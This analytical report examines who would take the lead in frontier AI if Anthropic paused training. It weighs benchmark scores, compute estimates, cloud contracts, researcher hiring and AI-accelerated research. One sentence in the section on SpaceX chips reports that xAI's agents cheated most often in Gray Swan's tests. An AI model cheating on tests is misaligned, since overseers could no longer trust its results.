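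OpenAI is stronger in science. GPT-6.2 Astra led a benchmark in which agents carry out scientific research on a computer, and came second to Fable 5.2 on difficult physics problems. A broader benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis reversed the top two. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, biology, law and AI research. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first but called it bad at software engineering. They chose areas where they expect frontier models to have the greatest impact, so their weights differ from those of Artificial Analysis. Neither set of weights is designed to predict who would build the strongest next model.

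In mathematics, the usual benchmarks can no longer separate the leaders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. Two models that both score close to 100% could differ greatly on harder problems. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to reach this point within one to three years. Artificial Analysis dropped 30 of the 70 questions in its physics benchmark because seven frontier models had each solved them on all five attempts.

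Most scores also don't show how consistent a model is. Artificial Analysis runs FrontierCode three times and averages the results. A model that always solves the same half of the tasks gets 50%, and so does one that solves every task half the time, but the first is much easier to rely on for long unsupervised projects. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026), a paper from a team at Google, tested consistency on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question, their average fell to 86%. Models a point or two apart on single-try benchmarks could therefore differ more in reliability.

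### xAI and Meta

xAI was level with OpenAI in second place as recently as 1 September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol 61 points each. Meta was third among developers a few days later. By 27 October both had fallen back. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and the next model was Google's Argon with 50, so no model from xAI or Meta could have been less than eight points behind the leader. At the index's recent pace of 3.5 points a month, that is more than two months.

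Elon Musk's assessment was similar. On 10 November he said that Grok 4.8, which xAI had not yet released, was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, and predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, according to *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (International Business Times UK, 2026). The admission is useful because it covers an unreleased model that Musk had a commercial reason to praise. His forecast is less reliable, and even if it comes true, xAI will not catch up with Opus 5.5, October's leader, until January or February 2027. By mid-November, Fable 5.2 had already scored six points above Opus 5.5.

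xAI and Meta are both strong at particular kinds of work. Meta's Muse Wonder led a benchmark on long professional documents in October, and both Muse Wonder and xAI's Grok 4.7 beat Gemini 4 Carbon at producing business documents. A developer can also climb several places within two months, as Google did in the autumn. xAI or Meta could therefore take the lead during a long pause, but their public models give little reason to expect either to do so within a few weeks.

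### What the scores cost

Anthropic's Fable 5.2 leads the index, but it cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes per task. Neon scored four points lower, but cost $6.44 and took about 21 minutes. Developers let users choose how much effort a model puts into a problem, and more effort generally raises both the score and the cost. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, which cost about ten times as much.

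Some of the gap between first and second place may therefore come from how long each model works on a problem. If so, the real lead is shorter than the scores suggest, because a rival can give its existing model more time much sooner than it can train a better one. A company that uses models in its own research can also run more experiments on the same chips if its model needs less computing power. Prices are only a rough guide to how much each model needs, because they include the company's profit margin or discount.

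Safety filters affect the comparison in the opposite direction. When a user's request triggers a filter on a Fable model, an older Claude model may answer instead. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on roughly 8% of Claude Fable 5's index tasks. If the older model did worse on those tasks, the published score understates what Fable could do without the filter. Anthropic's own researchers may not face the same restrictions.

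### The models that outsiders can't test

Public indices rank only the models that testers can use, and a developer's best model may not be among them. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 as the leader even though customers could not use it. Google opened Carbon only to selected users at first, but Artificial Analysis was able to test it. Outside evaluators could not test Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

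This makes the leader's true lead hard to calculate:

true lead = public lead + leader's unreleased progress − rival's unreleased progress

Suppose the public lead is one month, and each company's best internal model could be zero to four months ahead of its best public one. If the leader's internal model is four months ahead and the rival's is no better than its public one, the true lead would be five months. If the reverse is true, the rival would already be three months ahead. Anthropic's late-November hold on new releases will widen the gap between its public and internal models if it keeps improving the internal ones.

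Mathematical proofs offer a rare glimpse of what the companies have in reserve. In early November, the startup Physical Superintelligence used a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing, according to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026). On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, described both in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The next day OpenAI released solutions to two major open problems in optimisation, as the researcher Sophie Huiberts (2026) reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*

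VP ≠ VNP provides the most direct comparison, because both companies solved the same problem. They published on the same day, so OpenAI must have had its proof, or been very close to one, when Anthropic published. OpenAI's best model is therefore unlikely to have been far behind in mathematics. But the companies may have found their proofs at different times. Anthropic could have spent weeks checking its proof before publishing, or OpenAI could have finished first and waited to publish until Anthropic did. The two companies may also have used very different amounts of computing power and human help.

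Anthropic and OpenAI each had another result in early December. An internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026). Two days later, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reported. Alternating results of this importance are what one would expect if the companies were close, although two different theorems can't be used to measure a lead in months. The results support treating OpenAI as the most likely successor in the first weeks of an Anthropic pause, at least for mathematical research. They provide no evidence about Google's unreleased models, and Google's move from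 seventh place to first in the autumn is a good reason not to assume that those models are weaker.

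## Who has the computing power, and who would get the leader's

A rival that is close to the leader on benchmarks still needs enough chips to build something better. Developers use chips for final training runs, for many smaller experiments to decide how to train a model, for AI agents that do some of the research, and for serving customers. Research compute is the computing power a developer uses for experiments and training rather than for serving customers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments, not final training runs.

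Even a rich company needs time to expand its computing power. Chips have been scarce in 2026, and rental prices had risen by about 30% by May, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in 2025 that new hardware took about three months to install, though it later cut this to weeks. During a short pause, a rival would have to rely mostly on chips already running, including any the paused leader gave up.

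### Owning chips and using them

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, more than any other company. Its AI division, Google DeepMind, probably had access to less than half of it. Google rents many of its chips to other firms and uses others for products such as search and advertising. Meta also uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements for its social networks.

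OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025 and added SpaceX in 2026. Google and SpaceX also build models that compete with Claude.

To compare fleets of different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit calculations a chip is rated to do per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 is rated at about 2.3 times the H100's figure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit doesn't measure how well a developer uses its chips, and it leaves out some improvements that matter for running agents. A November summary in Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

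### Computing power at the end of 2025

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much computing power the five largest American developers were using in December 2025. It lists xAI under its new name, SpaceXAI. The figures are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | OpenAI's own figure for its electrical power |
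| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Estimated share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's electrical power |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Estimated share of Meta's chips |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX's statements about its data centres |

Epoch AI gives each uncertain quantity in an estimate a plausible range, draws many random combinations from those ranges, and reports the median result and the range that contains the central 90%. For Google, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts with chips equivalent to about 5 million H100s. About 69% were installed and running, which leaves 3.4 million, and DeepMind could use about 46% of those, or 1.58 million. The 46% involves a lot of guesswork. Epoch AI thinks the true share could be anywhere from 32% to 67%, which is the main reason DeepMind's interval is so wide.

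The estimate for Anthropic is based on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data centre capacity, compared with OpenAI's 1.9. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making its rival look small, so Epoch AI allowed for a larger error and checked the result against what it knew of two Amazon sites, which probably supplied Anthropic with 0.5 to 0.7 million H100-equivalents by themselves. Anthropic's reported bill for cloud computing in 2025, however, suggests a lower figure than the memo's. It was only 42% of OpenAI's, although the memo implies that Anthropic had about 74% as much power. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, or paid less for them.

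It is unclear whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more computing power, because DeepMind's interval contains OpenAI's. The order of DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta is also uncertain. OpenAI's and Anthropic's intervals overlap too, but Epoch AI is almost certain that OpenAI was well ahead of Anthropic, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money. xAI was probably fifth, since its interval overlaps only with the bottom of Meta's.

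### Growth since then

All these fleets have probably grown a great deal in 2026. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that his company would spend about $50 billion in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025.

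If each company's computing power grew as fast as its spending, Anthropic would have about 4.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and OpenAI about 5.2 million. Anthropic would catch up around April 2027. In May, Epoch AI cited forecasts that also gave the two companies similar capacity, with 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026.

Anthropic's spending probably exaggerates how fast it is catching up. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which attributed $5.0 billion of the third-quarter bill to short-term rentals. According to the filing, these cost "significantly more" than similar computing power under multi-year contracts. Anthropic was paying extra to get chips quickly, so its computing power will have grown more slowly than its bill.

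Anthropic has also committed to far more computing power than it uses now. By 10 November its purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, had reached $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within a year of the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Some of this computing power may never arrive, because about $213.8 billion of the commitments can be terminated or depend on conditions such as a supplier finding the money to build. OpenAI forecasts internally that it will have a capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027.

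### How much goes to research

A developer that uses most of its chips to serve customers may have less research compute than a smaller rival. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and customers in 2025. Anthropic's prospectus shows that in the first half of 2026 it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on serving customers (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

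Those figures would put research at 80% of the total, but they are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's overall computing bill. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts that bill at $5.6 billion in the second quarter, and it was reportedly about $3 billion in the first. If the total over the two quarters was $8.6 billion and customers accounted for $2.4 billion, research accounted for about 72%. Even 72% is well above OpenAI's share in 2025.

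The difference is large enough to cancel much of OpenAI's advantage. If Anthropic was already devoting 70% of its computing power to research at the end of 2025, it had about 0.83 million H100-equivalents for that purpose, compared with OpenAI's 0.87 million. Epoch AI tentatively infers from Google's research spending that DeepMind had about a million. By this measure, none of the three had a clear advantage in building the next model.

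A successor could also move chips from other work into research. If OpenAI moved a tenth of its 2025 fleet from serving customers to research, its research compute would rise by 20%, from 0.87 million to 1.05 million, though it would lose revenue. Google has more room to do this because so much of its fleet is outside DeepMind. Even without any of Anthropic's chips, giving DeepMind another tenth of Google's running chips would have raised DeepMind's total from 1.58 million to 1.92 million, above the median estimate for OpenAI.

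### What a paused leader could do with its chips

If Anthropic stopped training new models, it would have to find another use for most of its research compute. The simplest choice would be to keep the chips and use them for customers and safety research. Rivals would get none of that compute directly, and might find it harder to expand because chips are scarce. Customers could get faster service or higher usage limits, and safety researchers could run experiments they now have to ration. These experiments would have to stay within the terms of the pause, since the same chips can run any kind of research, and some methods for making a model more reliable also make it more capable.

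Anthropic could also sublet some chips to recover its costs, if its contracts allow it. In a shortage, the highest bidder would probably be another AI developer. SpaceX has already shown that a developer may rent chips to its competitors if they pay enough. Anthropic could refuse its closest rivals and rent to universities or hospitals instead, but probably for a lower price.

Anthropic could instead end its rentals and let the owners decide how to use the computing power. This would have the greatest effect on who leads, because some owners have their own frontier models. The table shows what would have happened if Anthropic had given up 0.5 million H100-equivalents, about 42% of its fleet, at the end of 2025. The figures are Epoch AI's medians, in millions.

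| Developer | Before | DeepMind gets the chips | OpenAI gets the chips | xAI gets the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.74 | 2.24 | 1.74 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 2.08 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.12 |

If DeepMind got the chips, it would have about 20% more computing power than OpenAI. If OpenAI got them, its lead over DeepMind would grow from 10% to more than 40%. If xAI got them, it would pass Meta but still be far behind OpenAI and DeepMind. Who gets the chips could therefore matter as much as the small benchmark gaps between OpenAI and Google.

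A transfer of this size to DeepMind would have been close to the maximum in 2025. By Epoch AI's figures, about 0.54 million of Anthropic's 1.19 million H100-equivalents were Trainium2 chips, which belong to Amazon. Google owned only some of the rest, and it has other uses for any chips Anthropic returned. If Google passed on only 46% of the returned chips to DeepMind, matching DeepMind's estimated share of Google's whole fleet, DeepMind would have 1.81 million H100-equivalents, barely more than OpenAI. Google could rent the remainder to OpenAI, which is one of its cloud customers.

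Amazon has its own AI division, but Epoch AI considers it much less advanced than Google's or Meta's. Amazon would therefore be more likely to look for another developer to rent the computing power. OpenAI is an obvious candidate because it became an Amazon customer in February and has agreed to use Trainium chips.

### What the contracts allow

Anthropic would probably keep most of its chips, because its largest contracts require minimum payments whether or not it uses the chips. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists these payments. The table also includes Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX, from *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

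| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | How it can end early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less than the minimum |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | June 2033 | If Microsoft breaks the contract, or for capacity it hasn't delivered |
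| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Either side can give 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

If Anthropic paused, it would save no money by leaving chips from Google or Amazon idle, so it would have good reason to keep using them. Google could offer to release Anthropic from the contract and take the chips back for DeepMind, but it would give up an average of about $16.5 billion a year. Google also owns part of Anthropic and would not want it to fail.

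Anthropic could afford to keep paying for computing for a long time. At the end of September it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly twice what it then owed for computing over the following year. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion and computing costs were $9.9 billion. But Kahn reports that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. If they moved to better models during a long pause, Anthropic could eventually struggle to meet its minimum payments.

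Lenders have prepared for the possibility that Anthropic defaults. In early 2026, investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic leases for five years. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains that if Anthropic defaults, the chip company Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the machines. At one of the data centres meant to house Anthropic's chips, Google can take over the building's lease if the company that rents it stops paying. Google would be a natural buyer for the TPUs because it designed them. These arrangements would matter only if a pause lasted long enough to ruin Anthropic's finances.

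If Anthropic paused, it would probably drop the SpaceX rental first, since short-term computing power is the most expensive and a halt in training would leave it with spare chips. Anthropic already plans to replace its short-term rentals with cheaper long-term capacity. In June SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that, if the agreements ended, it could easily rent the chips to other customers or use them for its own models.

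These chips could not change hands quickly. Either side can give notice from January 2027 under one agreement and from March 2027 under the other, so the chips could be free by early April and the end of May, respectively. A six-week pause beginning in December 2026 would end before Anthropic could return any of them under the agreements. A six-month pause would give SpaceX enough time to get them all back, though a new user would still need time to train a model on them.

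The chips that Anthropic rents from SpaceX would be a substantial gain for whichever developer got them. Under the terms that SpaceX published in June, Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month, after a cheaper start-up period, for about 325,000 chips, worth roughly 0.5 million H100-equivalents. By October it had agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered everything, which Anthropic expected to happen in December. That would pay for about 1.3 million H100-equivalents at June's price, or about 0.9 million at the higher price that Google pays SpaceX.

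According to Epoch AI's forecasts, SpaceX's two main sites will together have about 2.1 million H100-equivalents by early 2027. After SpaceX supplies Anthropic, Google and a smaller customer, xAI would have roughly 0.4 to 0.8 million left. If Anthropic returned its share and SpaceX kept it, xAI's supply would at least double. A pause would then strengthen xAI, the rival whose agents cheated most often in Gray Swan's tests. But SpaceX may take the chips back even if Anthropic never pauses. Elon Musk said the lease was short "because we might need the compute back", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*.

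Google might get the chips instead. It already rents 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, and from 2027 it can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Musk says Google wants more (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). SpaceX would then have to choose between renting the chips to a competitor and using them for Grok.

The new chips a paused leader declined could matter more than the old ones it returned. A fleet that quadruples every year doubles in six months. If Anthropic stopped expanding for that long, the chips it turned down would equal its entire starting fleet, and suppliers could sell them to someone else. Anthropic is unlikely to stop completely, because it has already contracted for much of the new capacity. A leader that wanted to keep chips away from its rivals would have to keep accepting deliveries during the pause, even though it no longer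 needed the chips for training.

If OpenAI were the leader and paused, fewer of its chips would return directly to a frontier rival, because its main suppliers in 2025 did not include Google or SpaceX. Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave could still rent them to a rival. Anthropic and Meta are both customers of CoreWeave, and Anthropic's contract with Microsoft began in November. If Google were the leader and paused, it could reassign DeepMind's chips within the company, and no outside owner would press it to give them up.

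### Large fleets without the best models

Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) called computing capacity "the currency of the AI race" and the factor most likely to decide who wins. OpenAI had just told investors that its greater capacity gave it an advantage over Anthropic. Two months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the Artificial Analysis index by five points.

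Meta is a clearer exception. Its estimated computing power at the end of 2025 was about a sixth less than Anthropic's, and the uncertainty intervals for the two estimates overlap almost completely. The company as a whole owned more chips than OpenAI rented. In late 2024 Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models. But the largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used only 32,000, and Meta never released the finished model. By late October 2026, Meta's best public model was at least eight points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index.

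xAI had more chips than it could use well. SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1, its older data centre near Memphis, to its other sites, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, which cites Bloomberg. It rented the site to Anthropic and kept training Grok 5 at the newer Colossus 2. Even without Colossus 1, xAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents available in mid-2026, nearly as many as Anthropic had six months earlier. This may have helped Grok 4.6 to tie for second place on 1 September, but xAI had fallen well behind again by the end of October.

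Computing power still has some value as a predictor. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had the three largest estimated fleets at the end of 2025, and they were the only companies to lead the Artificial Analysis index on any of the selected dates in 2026. If computing power had no effect on who led, three leaders drawn at random from these five companies would match the three largest fleets one time in ten. This is weak evidence, and the order within the top three doesn't match.

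Good models also bring in money for chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, before it signed many of its largest contracts. Large fleets and strong models therefore go together partly because successful developers can pay for more chips. A developer that received a paused leader's chips would not necessarily be as successful.

Taking the lead seems to require a large fleet of chips, but Meta and xAI probably already have one, so more chips alone might not change their position much. Before xAI could benefit from more chips, it would have to solve the kind of problem that led it to give up Colossus 1. Google would probably find a use for extra chips sooner, since it still rents computing power from SpaceX despite owning more than any other company.

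## Whether a rival has the researchers to take over

A developer that gets more chips still needs researchers to choose which experiments are worth the computing power and to judge whether a method that worked on a small model will also work on a much larger one. Anthropic's Science of Scaling team does this work. Its head, Ted Moskovitz, described the job in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* as working out "how to turn compute into smarter models".

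Some lessons come only from large models. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it relates words to one another, appeared in 2019. Researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, so its benefit was easy to miss. Epoch AI notes that it became crucial as models grew. Large training jobs also go wrong in ways that small ones don't, because chips fail and training can become unstable after weeks. OpenAI and Google have both trained models at or near the frontier, so this experience gives Anthropic less of an advantage over them than over smaller firms.

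Developers keep much of what they learn to themselves. When METR studied Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that it knows things its rivals don't, but outsiders can't tell how many months ahead that knowledge puts it.

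### What staff figures can show

Total headcount is a poor measure of research strength because it includes sales staff, lawyers and engineers who keep products running. Job advertisements are more specific. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a daily archive of openings at Anthropic and OpenAI, but an advertisement shows only whom a company wants to hire, and one opening can lead to several hires or none.

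In its 2025 *State of Talent Report*, the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that Anthropic kept 80% of its recruits for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, though OpenAI was larger and so had more people to lose. The figures also count an average engineer the same as someone who designed a flagship model. They are more than a year old and describe a time when Anthropic was growing fast and moving toward the frontier, so they may not show whether staff would stay at a company that had paused.

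### Meta's hiring campaign

Meta tried to recruit a frontier research team in the summer of 2025, after its Llama 4 models disappointed. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as its chief AI officer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed how widely it made such offers. By August, Meta had hired more than 50 AI researchers and engineers, according to the Wall Street Journal.

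Meta could not hire or keep every researcher it wanted by offering money. Wired reported that Meta approached more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, and that none had agreed to join by late July. Two researchers who left OpenAI for Meta returned to OpenAI within weeks.

Meta reached third place on the Artificial Analysis index in early September 2026, just over a year after the campaign began, but had fallen back by the end of October. The new team had built a competitive model, but not a leading one.

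Meta's hiring campaign is only one case, and Meta was rebuilding a weak programme at the time. A stronger company might absorb new researchers faster. Still, the campaign suggests that a developer outside the top three could not reach the frontier by hiring during a pause of a few months. OpenAI and Google wouldn't need to hire new teams, since their existing ones have built leading models.

### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

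Researchers now give a growing share of their work to AI agents, so a developer's research labour depends only partly on the size and skill of its human team. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed outside study of how this affects the pace of progress. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on staffing, computing power, AI use and the performance of unreleased models (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026).

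Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the change of pace is hard to see in public models alone. Outsiders who follow only released models could therefore miss a similar acceleration at a rival.

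METR tentatively attributed about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would still be going about 1.2 times as fast as before without it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. Because of the redactions, readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate.

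In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated what it would take to double the pace of AI progress. Because progress also comes from larger training runs, research methods would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so their own work would have to speed up by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. The easiest discoveries come first, so Cotra put the speed-up needed today at perhaps tenfold, with a great deal of uncertainty. She doubted that Anthropic could have achieved this by hiring, no matter how many people it added.

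### The labour-and-compute formula

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a simple formula for how researchers and computing power combine, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling both labour and chips doubles the pace of research. Doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%, because there aren't enough chips to test the extra ideas right away. Cotra's calculation uses a version of this model in which the two inputs have equal weight.

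In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli used Greenblatt's formula to challenge METR's 80%. He argued that when a company's researchers become faster, it has a strong reason to give them more computing power. If AI makes labour K times as productive and the company also multiplies research compute by K, labour contributes 55% of the resulting gain and compute 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to research compute, with other causes making up the remaining 20%. METR had ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which is separate from the compute a company spends on experiments.

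The 44% depends on Anthropic being able to add research compute in proportion to its researchers' speed. If chips had become much more expensive as Anthropic bought more, it would have added fewer, and more of the credit would belong to AI. The two sides may also be assigning credit differently. Anthropic would have had less use for the extra chips without faster researchers, so METR could reasonably have credited the chips' effect to AI.

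The disagreement matters a good deal for a potential successor. The more of Anthropic's acceleration comes from research compute, the more easily a rival with plenty of chips can match it. If nearly all of that acceleration comes from AI, the rival needs a model about as good as Anthropic's.

Suppose a rival has 0.7 times the leader's research labour but 1.3 times its research compute. Its pace relative to the leader's normal pace would be:

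0.7^0.55 × 1.3^0.45 ≈ 0.82 × 1.13 ≈ 0.92

The rival's extra chips make up for more than half of what it loses through weaker labour. If it starts two months of progress behind and the leader stops completely, it catches up in just under 2.2 months, about five days later than it would at the leader's normal pace.

Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and also finds 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, which would lower the rival's pace to 0.84 times the leader's. With those exponents reversed, the rival's pace would be 1.08 times the leader's. "Labour" here means how fast the same staff work, so a rival with 30% fewer researchers doesn't necessarily have 0.7 times the labour. Greenblatt considers extra people much less useful than extra speed. The formula also leaves out growth in the size of training runs, which he thinks accounts for about a third of AI progress.

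### What OpenAI's agents can do

OpenAI is the most likely successor in the first weeks of an Anthropic pause, and it has automated a good deal of its own research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises figures OpenAI published in November. OpenAI's agents completed without human intervention an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Some of this improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed.

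The agents are much better at some kinds of work than others. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI's researchers also complained about the agents' judgement. They credited the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development to people, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra.

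In October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, but research didn't necessarily go 5.7 times as fast. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, discussing earlier figures, noted that OpenAI's computing power had also grown substantially, which makes the agents' contribution hard to isolate. Tadepalli's objection to METR therefore applies to OpenAI too.

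In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to frontier agents for three months. If that reflects the agents' real value, a good internal model can make up for a large difference in staff. Agents run on chips, so a rival with spare computing power can turn some of it into research labour.

### When a small lead grows

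Each developer can use its best internal model to speed up work on the next one. If the leader has a better model, its researchers work faster and its lead may grow. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, reports a small experiment that gives some idea of the effect. Participants were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, which came out about four months later, and had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

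If that ratio held for all research and both companies had the same research compute, the leader would do research 1.38 times as fast as its rival under Greenblatt's formula (1.8^0.55), and would pull another 3.3 months ahead over a year. But Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is probably closer to one month than to four. If the speed-up built up evenly over the four months, a one-month lead would make the leader's research only about 8% faster. Over a year, that lead would grow to about two and a half months, assuming the speed advantage grows with it. One well-defined task is weak evidence for either figure, and the lead wouldn't grow at all if the rival's internal model were just as good.

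OpenAI probably has a similar model. Its agents already contribute to pretraining research, and its unreleased models have produced mathematical proofs comparable to those from Anthropic's. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. That figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 46%, because Anthropic counted work that Claude mostly carried out under human supervision, and weighted it by how long it would take a person. Both companies are automating research, so there is little reason to expect Anthropic to pull far ahead of OpenAI. Meta and xAI, whose best public models were more than two months behind in October, are more likely to fall further behind as research is automated.

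If the leader stops training models, its researchers keep the same AI assistant while those at rival companies get better ones.

### Where the leader's staff would go

A paused leader could move many of its researchers to safety work, as Anthropic has done with 100 people. Safety researchers also run experiments and train models, so those who moved could still use much of their expertise. But some people join a frontier developer because they want to build the most capable systems, and a rival could offer them that work.

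Researchers change employers for many reasons. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly over disagreements about safety. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, left for Anthropic in 2024 because he thought OpenAI had put new products ahead of safety. New firms don't always keep their researchers either. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two of the founders of Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

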